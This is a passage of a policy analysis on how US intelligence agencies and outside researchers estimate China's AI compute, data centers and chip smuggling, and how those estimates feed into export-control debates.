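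The AI Action Plan recommended that intelligence agencies work with the Energy Department and others to gather and share information on foreign frontier AI projects with national security implications. It also proposed that the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials to enforce chip export controls. To follow both recommendations, an agency would need to know where large numbers of chips are, but the plan doesn't have the force of law.

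Congress passed the 2026 intelligence act as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Section 6623 gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write a strategy for intelligence on "critical and emerging technologies", a category that normally includes AI and advanced computing. The strategy must cover sharing that intelligence with other departments, including those that handle export controls. The Director must send it to Congress but need not publish it.

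Two other sections deal directly with China. Section 6707 creates a single manager for all intelligence collection on the country until the end of 2030. Section 6706 requires the Director to send Congress a list of Chinese businesses and research institutions that support the military. This requirement overlaps with Strider's work on the military ties of the organizations behind China's AI data centers.

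No section title in the act mentions foreign data centers or compute. Congress ordered a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most formal joint judgment, on Chinese biotechnology. The Director may add other sectors that seem related, but that section does not require the Director to include AI.

The Senate's bill for 2027 would go further by requiring the Director to report on the risks at least 90 days before the government licenses an export of advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools or American model weights. The report would cover the likely end uses, the chance that the technology ends up in China, and how intelligence agencies would check compliance with the license. For a large shipment to Malaysia or the Gulf, checking compliance would presumably include watching the data center that receives the chips. The committee wrote that it knew of no existing formal mechanism for giving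 the President and Congress such an assessment before an important export.

House lawmakers have focused on open-source intelligence. Their version of the 2026 act included major reforms that the final law left out, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). This year's bill would require the agencies to tell Congress how much money and how many people they devote to open-source work, share the results better, and evaluate how AI could help with collection. These provisions would make it easier for an analyst at one agency to find out that another has already bought a database of Chinese data centers.

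Each bill also has a provision that could hinder outsiders. The House bill would restrict the public release of sensitive images by satellite companies under contract with the government, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). Vantor, Planet and BlackSky all have such contracts, and if "sensitive" is defined broadly, the restriction could cover much more than images of battlefields. The Senate bill would stop one intelligence budget account from funding analytic collaboration by nonprofits that take money from foreign governments, except those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A think tank with a grant from the Japanese or German government could lose the chance to work with the agencies using money from that account.

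Neither bill appears to have become law yet. The 2026 act passed as part of the annual defense authorization, and *Defense, 2027*, an undated spending summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee, cites the next defense authorization by its bill number.

### What the agencies can add

Intelligence agencies can combine images with sources that no think tank has. The table compares the likely evidence for a campus such as Horinger. The middle column lists what agencies could use, because nobody outside them knows what they have collected there.

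| Question | What agencies could use | What outsiders use |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips are inside, and how many? | Intercepted messages, human sources, purchase records | Cooling equipment and estimates of Huawei's sales |
| Are the servers running? | Infrared images, sources at the site or the power company | Moving fans, vapor, parked cars |
| Who uses them? | Intercepted messages, records from cloud companies | Leases, tenders, news reports |
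| How much heat can the cooling remove? | Sharper images, engineering documents | Commercial images and product specifications |
| Who can check the answer? | People with the right clearance | Anyone who reads the method |

Secret imagery probably adds less than people expect, because even a very sharp picture of a roof doesn't show the chips under it. In 2019 President Trump published a picture of a failed Iranian rocket launch, apparently from a secret American satellite. Outside experts estimated its resolution at about 10 cm or better, at least three times as sharp as the best images ordinarily sold commercially. Images that sharp would help an analyst identify cooling equipment and measure fans, and could have prevented the mistake at Fairwater.

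Infrared could be more useful because it might show how much heat a building gives off, and therefore how hard its computers are working. NGA's guide lists infrared sensors among its sources but doesn't specify whether they could measure the heat from a single hall. Outsiders have only SatVu and a few coarser instruments for measuring heat.

Most of the uncertainty about Horinger concerns facts that someone in China has written down. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for the campus is about four times their lowest. A reliable delivery list would establish the number and type of chips, and an electricity bill would show how heavily they were being used. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, or the CIA, which recruits human sources, might obtain such a document. But an official might exaggerate a project's size in a message to a superior, and a human source may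 be guessing or lying.

The U.S. government also has less secret ways to track chips made or designed by American companies. The Commerce Department sees export license applications and can demand company records in an investigation, and customs officers can inspect shipments. ChinaTalk could not get cloud companies to answer questions about their Chinese customers, but investigators may be able to compel answers. Company records would help most with rented and smuggled compute, where satellite images are nearly useless, and least with Huawei's chips, which American companies may never handle.

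But one part of the government doesn't automatically share its information with another. In the 2026 act, Congress ordered a strategy that covers sharing intelligence with the departments that enforce export controls. That section of the act doesn't mention those departments sharing company records with intelligence agencies, though an analyst trying to count China's compute would want those records just as much.

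### What outsiders may do better

Tracking data centers takes unusual technical knowledge. Agencies can hire engineers who have it, but AI companies compete for the same engineers and pay far more. The Senate's 2027 bill includes a fellowship that would send intelligence staff to technology companies and have them bring back what they learn, which suggests that the committee sees a shortage of this expertise.

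Chinese-language research gives outsiders only a limited advantage. Strider's list and the completion filing for Building 2 at Horinger both came from Chinese texts, but intelligence agencies employ many people who read Chinese. Outsiders may have more time, because a specialist at a research firm can spend a month on one city's planning notices while a government analyst is answering urgent questions about Taiwan. Outsiders can also visit sites, as SemiAnalysis's staff did when they walked through a campus in Ulanqab. American intelligence officers could hardly have done that openly.

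Outsiders' clearest advantage is that strangers can correct their estimates. ChinaTalk's readers publicly challenged its figures, and Epoch AI's public log shows revisions such as the large cut to its Wuhu estimate. Secret estimates can stay wrong for longer because fewer people see them.

The agencies have their own checks. Analysts must follow common standards, which the Senate bill would write into law. The 2026 act also requires NGA and several other agencies to survey their staff about bias and political pressure. These checks could catch an analyst who slants a conclusion to please a superior, but they are less likely to catch one who uses the wrong power rating for a Huawei server, unless a reviewer knows the right one.

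Agencies can also read everything outsiders publish while revealing almost nothing in return. For example, an NGA analyst could start from Epoch AI's figures for Horinger and replace the assumption that 76% of the racks are full with the true number. The secret estimate would then be more accurate than the public one, and Epoch AI might never learn that its assumption was wrong.

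## Do public findings change official estimates?

Outsiders would probably not find out for many years if an NGA analyst used a public figure for Horinger. A directive from the Director of National Intelligence requires American intelligence reports to list their sources, including published ones, so a single declassified report on Chinese compute could show whether its analysts relied on Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis. Until the government releases one, outsiders have only indirect evidence from what officials said before and after a public finding, which numbers they used, and what Congress asked them to study.

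### Four effects and the evidence for each

| Effect | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | An agency learns of something it had missed | An official admits not having known, or a revised estimate credits the outside work |
| Confirmation | An agency already held the same view and becomes more confident | An official statement from before the finding that already points to it |
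| Freedom to speak | Officials openly discuss something they had kept secret | Vague statements before the finding and specific ones soon after |
| Forced reply | Officials have to answer a claim they think is wrong | A public denial, or a study that Congress orders |

It is hardest to detect when a public finding confirms an official estimate, because an agency that already had the right number has nothing to change. Officials also have a motive to say they already knew, since it protects their agency's reputation, and nobody can check that claim without the secret record. An admission that the agency didn't know is better evidence of what it knew, because the admission is embarrassing.

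The same finding can affect offices differently. Imagery analysts may have watched a site for two years while the people who investigate chip smuggling have not heard of it.

A change in policy doesn't prove that an estimate changed. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented chips to Chinese companies. The US Commerce Department was already investigating it. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, press reports said that the department had paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer got in touch. It had also delayed for months in adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms. Leaks about the case came out in November 2026, and on November 23 the department listed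 Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities. The publicity probably changed what officials did, but they had long suspected the company, and there is no sign that their count of the chips changed.

### What official documents reveal about their sources

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, has a chapter on China's AI industry. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the commission said China has a considerable shortage of compute, mainly because of American export controls. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported that the Chinese military wants Nvidia chips and that Chinese processors still lag behind American ones.

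These conclusions come from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is an advisory body, not an intelligence agency. Congress created it in 2000 to report on trade with China and recommend laws. It has no satellites or spies of its own and relies on hearings, staff research and outside studies it pays for. For its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), it held six public hearings and heard 50 expert witnesses, some from think tanks and research institutes. Its members also receive classified briefings.

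Outside estimates can therefore reach a congressional report through a witness, a footnote or a commissioned study, and a conclusion in the same report may also rest on secret information. Readers can't easily tell from the word "considerable" which kind of source was used. The word fits Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, but it would also fit a ratio of three or twenty. Even a direct citation of Epoch AI would show only that Congress's advisers had read its work, not that NGA or the CIA had used it.

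Other official documents reveal even less. On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models that has a classified annex. If the annex confirms or corrects a public estimate, only people with clearance will know. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, but gave no figure for how much compute those companies rent, which ChinaTalk had estimated at about 1 million H100e. The officials who wrote the rule may have used that estimate, a better one or none.

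### The data centers planned in Xinjiang

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers in the deserts of western China, mostly in Xinjiang. Most of the capacity was planned for a single state-backed compound. Bloomberg's reporters had studied investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The chip count came from these documents, though satellite images can confirm that data halls are being built.

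Those documents described what companies hoped to install, but not how they would get chips they could not legally buy without American licenses. In a passage reproduced on the link blog skybrian-links, Bloomberg wrote that it had found no evidence that China had amassed, or could amass, 115,000 banned chips. Nvidia responded that smuggled products were no basis for an efficient data center.

Two former senior Biden administration officials estimated that about 25,000 banned chips were already in China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. One of them said this was enough for only one medium-sized data center and was no cause for concern. Their estimate doesn't contradict the 115,000 figure, which includes chips that China planned to use but might not yet have.

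People familiar with the US government's smuggling investigations told Bloomberg that they had not known about the construction in Xinjiang. This is the clearest public sign that outsiders have told American officials something new about Chinese data centers. But imagery analysts elsewhere in the government may have been watching the site, and there is no public evidence that an agency revised its count of banned chips because of Bloomberg's story.

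The estimate of 25,000 now looks much too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 169,000 restricted chips into China in 2024 alone, with a 90% range of 66,000 to 440,000. The two former officials may have counted only known cases. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes to about 282,000 H100e, but it falls to roughly 30,000 without the two largest cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro. Detailed allegations against both companies appeared only after the Xinjiang story.

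The investigators also told Bloomberg that they knew of no smuggling network able to obtain more than 100,000 restricted processors and send them to one place. Later allegations make such a network more plausible. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in a case that Epoch AI equates to about 80,000 chips. Grunewald cites a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Courts have not yet tested most of these claims, Megaspeed denies smuggling, and none of the allegations shows that any chips reached Xinjiang.

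The Supermicro case also suggests that officials can know things long before they disclose them. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. News organizations had already found widespread evidence of smuggling in 2024, but the public had not heard of this particular scheme when the department imposed the hold.

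### The Commerce Department's figure for Huawei

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. This is a rare official estimate of Chinese compute that outsiders can compare with their own.

Kessler's maximum of 200,000 chips a year is far below Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, after little more than a year of shipping them in volume. Making that many at Kessler's maximum rate would take four and a half years. Cottier and Bye's estimate of about 105,000 910Cs at Horinger would alone account for more than half of his annual maximum.

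Kessler and Epoch AI could both be roughly right. Kessler spoke of production capacity, and if he meant chips made entirely in China, he would have left out those that Huawei assembled from dies made in Taiwan. The 3 million dies that RAND attributes to TSMC would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, and a large stockpile would let Huawei sell many more chips than Chinese factories could produce. But the testimony didn't make clear which chips Kessler's figure covered.

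By December, according to Bloomberg, White House officials now thought Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, at least ten times Kessler's figure for 2025. Chip factories don't grow that fast, so the officials had probably changed what they counted or which sources they trusted.

Outside estimates could have contributed to the higher official number. RAND published its figure for the dies in May 2025, before Kessler testified, and that figure implied more than 200,000 chips. But the new official number also appeared as President Trump was deciding to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China. The higher number was politically useful because selling H200s to China would do less harm if Huawei could already supply the country with millions of chips. The timing is therefore weak evidence that outside analysts persuaded anyone.

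### The missile silos of 2021

Cases involving nuclear weapons are better documented because Congress requires the Pentagon to publish an annual report on China's military. Outsiders can compare the reports published before and after a public discovery.

In June 2021 the Washington Post reported that Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies had used commercial images from Planet to find 119 apparent missile silos under construction near Yumen, in northwestern China. Domed shelters like those at a known missile training site covered many of the holes. The holes were about 3 km apart in a regular grid.

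Four weeks later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described a second field, near Hami in Xinjiang. They saw shelters over 14 silos and cleared ground for another 19, and inferred from the pattern that the field would have about 110. In August Roderick Lee, a researcher at a US Air Force institute, used commercial images to identify a third field in Inner Mongolia, which later turned out to have about 40. The three fields had room for about 270 missiles, when China had roughly 20 silos for intercontinental missiles.

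US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, wrote on Twitter the day after the second discovery that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along" about a growing threat. If that was true, the finding mostly confirmed what the command already knew. The command also had an interest in the publicity, because it was asking Congress to pay for new American missiles.

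The Pentagon's 2020 report partly supports the command's statement. In it, the Pentagon had already said that China seemed to be expanding its silo-based force and would at least double its warhead stockpile, then in the low 200s, within ten years. But the Pentagon had not told the public about hundreds of new silos. In November 2021 it confirmed that China was building three silo fields with hundreds of silos in total, and forecast that China would have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030.

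The forecast probably rose from about 400 warheads to 1,000 because American agencies had followed the construction with their own satellites and the government then chose to say more, not because outside analysts had found the silos. The public discoveries probably made it easier for the government to speak, since confirming a silo field that had already been on newspaper front pages revealed little about American satellites. But the Pentagon might have described the fields that November anyway, so even this effect is uncertain.

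The discoveries had a clearer effect outside the government. Members of Congress, allies and the public could now examine evidence they had had to take on trust before.

### The tunnels of 2011

Ten years earlier, a Georgetown University project had suggested, from much weaker evidence, that China's tunnels could hold as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most other estimates of the Chinese arsenal ran from 80 to 400. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown, had spent three years with students studying the tunnels where China hides its nuclear missiles, a network that Chinese media had described as about 5,000 km long. They used satellite images, translated Chinese military writing, blog posts and a television drama about the missile force.

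The tunnels were real, but their length is weak evidence of the number of warheads. A country with few missiles has good reason to dig long tunnels, because an attacker then can't tell where the missiles are.

One of the critics' two main objections was that China didn't have enough plutonium. Outside experts estimated that it had produced about 1.8 tonnes for weapons, enough for 450 warheads at 4 kg each. Arming 3,000 warheads would take 12 tonnes, and to produce that much, China would have had to run many more reactors than anyone had seen.

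The other objection was to the sources. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the large warhead numbers back through Chinese websites to a 1995 post on an internet discussion group. The websites had copied from each other, which made them look like several sources that agreed.

Even so, the study circulated among senior people at the Pentagon, and a defense official told the Washington Post that the government was checking its estimates against classified information. In August 2012 General Robert Kehler, the head of Strategic Command, publicly rejected the claim that China had hundreds or thousands more warheads than intelligence agencies believed, and put the arsenal at several hundred.

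In the defense authorization act for 2013, Congress ordered Strategic Command to report on the tunnel network and on whether American conventional and nuclear weapons could destroy the tunnels and their contents. That is a reasonable question however many warheads China has. The claim led to a denial and a study, but no later official estimate came close to 3,000 warheads. The Pentagon's 2020 estimate was about 200.

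Checking a wrong claim takes analysts away from other work, but it can be worthwhile if it exposes a weak assumption. The students had also collected a lot of Chinese material on the tunnels, which remained useful even though the warhead estimate failed.

### What carries over to data centers

Outsiders could count the silos accurately because each one is a separate structure with a known purpose. They counted about 270 across the three fields, and the Pentagon later counted at least 300, a difference of about 10%. The estimates for chips are far less precise. The top of Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger is about four times the bottom, and Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a factor of more than five.

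Counting the halls at a data center campus is like counting missile silos, and a government agency would probably get the same number as Epoch AI. It is harder to tell what the halls contain, because finished halls, like silos, can be partly or completely empty. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos, perhaps a third of the total. A 2021 estimate that assumed every silo would soon hold a missile would have been far too high.

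Even an inspection on the ground may not settle how many chips there are. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses. But it had also told US officials that it visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they didn't have the servers. The count is still disputed, even though Nvidia knew what it had sold and could go inside the buildings, and chips, unlike missile silos, can be moved between inspections.

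The plutonium argument carries over better. A country can't have more Huawei chips than the available dies and memory allow, so analysts can use supply limits to spot an exaggerated claim even when they can't see the chips. But these limits are looser than the one on plutonium. China had stopped making plutonium for weapons long before 2011, so experts were estimating a roughly fixed stock, while chip factories add to the supply every month and smugglers bring in more. The officials who doubted the Xinjiang plans also relied on a supply argument, and they seem to have underestimated smuggling.

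Maps of data centers can help investigate chip smuggling by showing that there is nowhere to put the chips. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald notes that running them would take more than 100 MW, while all of Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred in total. If observers could establish that Thailand had no suitable hall with that much power, investigators would have good reason to look for the servers elsewhere. Satellite images can also sometimes show that the building in the paperwork doesn't exist.

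American agencies had watched Chinese missile sites for decades before 2021, so outsiders were unlikely to surprise them by finding silos. The agencies probably have less experience with data centers and chip supply, and some of the evidence is in local tenders that a smuggling investigator in Washington may never read. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of finding something new about compute than about missiles, though their findings about compute are harder to prove.

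### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when someone receives the same information through several channels and mistakes them for independent sources. Karber's warhead figure is one example. The same thing could easily happen with estimates of compute, as the publicity around Xinjiang shows.

Tom's Hardware, RCR Wireless, The Asia Business Daily and Quartz all took the figure of about 115,000 chips from Bloomberg's investigation, so search results can make it look better supported than it is. The Asia Business Daily also overstated the finding in its English headline, which described China as securing the chips, although Bloomberg had found only plans. Quartz put the number of planned chips next to a think tank's estimate of how many had already been smuggled, and a hurried reader could easily take one number as support for the other.

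The problem is less obvious in estimates of smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. ChinaTalk's total for 2024 and 2025 is 452,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's is about 660,000. The ranges overlap substantially, so the three research groups appear to agree.

ChinaTalk used the CNAS number for 2024 as its starting point. For half of its model, Epoch AI multiplied the number of illegal chip sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and it took both ranges for 2024 from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the mistake affects all three estimates. Epoch AI discloses these connections and thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for commenting on its work.

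The other half of Epoch AI's model is more independent. It starts with indictments and news reports of missing chips, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI says the evidence can't rule out a detection rate of 10% or 80%, either of which would give a very different total.

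Two entries, Supermicro at about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed at 111,000, also make up nearly 90% of the total in the list of cases. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, that entry should shrink or disappear. The Supermicro entry comes from the US Justice Department, so an intelligence analyst who cited Epoch AI's list as outside support for the department's view of smuggling would be counting the department's own evidence twice.

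The best protection against circular reporting is to trace each number to the original observation, then check how much of the estimate holds without it. Readers can do this with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate because its sources and assumptions are public. It is harder when the original source is an unnamed official. Suppose an official anonymously tells a reporter about a suspicious shipment, a think tank adds the story to its database, and an agency later cites the database as independent confirmation of the official's claim. The think tank can't know that its entry came from the same official, and an agency analyst who recognizes the tip may not be allowed to warn the think tank.

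## How are public estimates used in the argument over AI policy?

On November 12, 2026, Cottier and Bye published their Horinger study, whose subtitle put Huawei's campus at roughly 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Eleven days later, Mainenti (2026) used the figure in *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite*, an article for Brazilian readers, to argue that China's data centers have enough electricity but too few chips.

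China is probably short of chips, but Horinger having only about 7% of Colossus 2's compute doesn't prove it. On Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 gets about 2.4 times as much compute from each megawatt, because its chips are more efficient, and uses about six times as much power. Nobody can tell from an image why Huawei has only 170 MW running at Horinger. It may have lacked chips for more, or it may have wanted them elsewhere, since Horinger had only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold.

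Mainenti also garbled a comparison from SemiAnalysis, writing that a Chinese data center with the same processing capacity as an American one would have only 40% of its computing power, which is a contradiction. SemiAnalysis was comparing the energy efficiency of chips, so the 40% applies to a Chinese and an American site with the same electrical power.

The 7% figure compares one campus with the largest AI data center in the world, so it doesn't measure China as a whole either. Epoch AI's data support quite different percentages, depending on what a writer chooses to compare.

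| What is compared | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|
| Horinger and Colossus 2, November 2026 | 7% |
| The same, at the two ends of Horinger's 90% range | 3% to 12% |
| Horinger and Colossus 2, with the December estimate for Colossus 2 | 5.5% |
| VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Colossus 2, December 2026 | 8% |
| Compute of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia make in 2026 | Under 4% |
| All AI compute sold since 2022 | 14% |

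The comparisons of single sites help show whether a Chinese developer could match the largest American training run in one place. The 14% figure is a better guide to how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, though it should be higher if chips rented abroad count as Chinese.

### The compute gap as evidence that controls work

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire replied in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that Huawei was falling further behind and that this was evidence the export controls were working.

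Most of McGuire's evidence is about chips, not buildings. McGuire generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and found that it would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make about 800,000 that year, so the assumption was realistic, but the conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia still holds. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei, worth 880,000 H100e, and 23 million H100e from Nvidia.

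McGuire's strongest point about data centers is a forecast of what China could build if Nvidia sold it 3 million H200s in a year. If four large companies split the chips equally, each could put 750,000 in a single data center, which would have been almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating at the time. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so each site would have about nine times Horinger's compute. Colossus 2 has since grown to about twice the compute of one of these sites, so they would no longer be the world's largest, but they would be far larger than anything outsiders have found in China.

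A gap between Chinese and Western AI computing doesn't show what caused it. Chinese chips were already far behind before the United States restricted AI chip sales in October 2022. According to Epoch AI, the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018 and three times as fast in July 2025. Someone who looked only at those two numbers might conclude that the controls had failed.

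Evidence about how Huawei's chips are made supports McGuire's case much better than the size of any campus does, but none of it is visible in satellite images. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. The controls also limit China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the controls constrain Huawei's most important ways of scaling up.

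### The case that controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called export controls a failure. In May 2025 he complained that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*. On this view, the controls give Chinese developers a reason to build on Huawei's chips, and the United States loses sales and influence over the technology. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but the argument may still be right.

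At first sight, Horinger is good evidence for this claim, because the campus has about 113,000 Huawei chips and apparently none from Nvidia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes what may become another example, a data center that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek is building for at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips.

But Horinger's chips contain key foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, as well as the dies from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled much of this material. A campus full of 910Cs is therefore partly evidence of gaps in the export controls, and it reveals little about what Chinese factories can make.

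DeepSeek's site would be a better test, because the 950DT depends more on Chinese manufacturing. Each 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so 160,000 of them would equal about 80,000 H100e, roughly the same as Horinger. They would also take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. Huang is probably right that the controls push Chinese companies toward Huawei, but so far Huawei can't make enough chips to replace the ones those companies have lost.

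### The case that China already has enough

In April 2026 Huang made a different argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said China already had an enormous amount of compute, as well as data centers "sitting completely empty, fully powered". He added that China had enough energy to connect four or ten times as many chips if its chips were weaker.

Part of this is correct, because an inefficient chip is less of a handicap where electricity is cheap and plentiful. Huawei has also shown that it can connect many weak chips into a strong system. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that its CloudMatrix 384, with 384 chips, delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's competing 72-chip system.

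This approach requires many chips, and China is short of them. To match Nvidia's 2026 output, measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips instead of 1.5 million. Ten times its present production would still give it less than 40% of Nvidia's output. Patel repeatedly asked how many chips China could make, and Huang answered that Huawei had shipped "millions".

Adding weak chips also brings diminishing returns. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries that each have 2 million H100e. One reaches that total with about 1.55 million chips, many of them new and concentrated in a few data centers. The other needs about 7 million, mostly older or weaker ones. The second country's chips have to exchange more data over slow links and spend more time waiting, so it could not train the same models despite the equal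 total.

Empty data centers may even be an argument against selling China more chips. At the power use assumed earlier for an H100, 3 million H200s would need about 4.4 GW, more than the roughly 3.8 GW that all the AI chips now in China would use. The chips would take years to have their full effect if China had to build halls for them first, but buyers could start using them within months if powered halls are standing empty. Patel similarly told Huang that, with so much spare energy, China would gain compute from every chip it was sold.

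Huang also said in the interview that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. Epoch AI estimates that it has about seven times as much as China. The essay *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* objects that Huang makes incompatible claims on many points. One argument for selling chips to China is that it already has plenty of compute, so more sales would change little. Another is that it has almost none, so sales are safe. These claims about China's compute can hardly both be true.

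### Why a big campus looks like strength

Everlyn and colleagues complained that the market had settled on two lazy assumptions about Chinese data centers, that China is big and that China is empty. The first makes China look threatening and the second makes it look wasteful. Huang combined them by treating the empty data centers as a reserve that China could draw on.

Some press coverage then failed to distinguish clearly between data center buildings and the computers in them. TechRadar's *'They have ghost cities, they have ghost data centers too'* said China has "enormous" amounts of compute, including a lot that goes unused, but a hall with power and no chips has no compute.

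State media encourage readers to judge data centers by size. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) gave the size of Envision's "world's largest" facility in Ulanqab as 120,000 square meters. Epoch AI estimates that the facility has about 3% of Colossus 2's compute, which a photograph of it would not show.

Foreign reporters can make a similar mistake without wanting to promote China. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, describes nearly 90 data centers planned for Ulanqab and says that China is swiftly catching up, but also that the United States has about ten times as many AI data centers. Whether China is catching up depends on how fast both countries are adding compute. Epoch AI expects Horinger to add about 60,000 H100e by early 2028, while its estimate for Colossus 2 rose by more than 200,000 H100e between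 November and December 2026. That increase could reflect either growth or a revision to the estimate.

Before-and-after images raise the same problem. Mainenti printed free satellite images of Horinger from 2021 and 2026, and a large campus appears in the later ones. They are good evidence of construction, but they include no American site for comparison. The Federation of American Scientists warns that news articles often use satellite images of data centers as attractive illustrations, without a proper, detailed analysis.

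China's electricity supply and construction speed both impress people. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) opens by describing two floating wind turbines as tall as a 73-story building. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*, reports Huang's claim that an American data center takes about three years to build, while the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend". China does build quickly, routinely finishing 100 MW data centers in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues. But fast construction adds little compute while chips are scarce.

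Empty halls also shouldn't be reassuring. They show that China can't fill its buildings under the current rules, but those rules can change much faster than anyone can build a data center.

### What Congress has used

The clearest attempt to write a national compute estimate into policy came from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China. The committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) summarizes his August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, which proposed letting China buy chips slightly better than the best it can mass-produce, while limiting its total AI compute to 10% of America's.

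Under such a cap, the choice of estimate could decide whether Nvidia may sell anything to China. Epoch AI's count of compute sold since 2022 puts China at about 14% of the American level, already over the limit. Huang's ratio of 100 to 1 puts it at 1%, which would let it buy much more. Tao gives the United States about 70% of global AI compute and China roughly 15%, which would put China at 21% of the American level. Tao credits Epoch AI, but those shares appear to come from a database of AI supercomputers, which covers only part of the world's AI compute.

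In December 2025 Moolenaar wrote again, this time about the H200 sales. He quotes SemiAnalysis's statement that "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He accepts that Huawei's CloudMatrix beats Nvidia's system but points out that CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips. Both supporters and opponents of controls therefore cite CloudMatrix.

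By the spring of 2026 Moolenaar had dropped the 10% cap. According to ChinaTalk, his SCALE Act would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale. Officials can compare two chips much more easily than they can measure a country's compute. They would still have to decide what "at scale" means, and a data center with 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would be useful evidence.

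ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* explains that another bill, the MATCH Act, would apply controls on chipmaking tools to China as a whole instead of to named companies. The article argues that these tools have received too little attention compared with chips. Data center maps are of little help in that debate because they show where chips ended up, not which machines made them.

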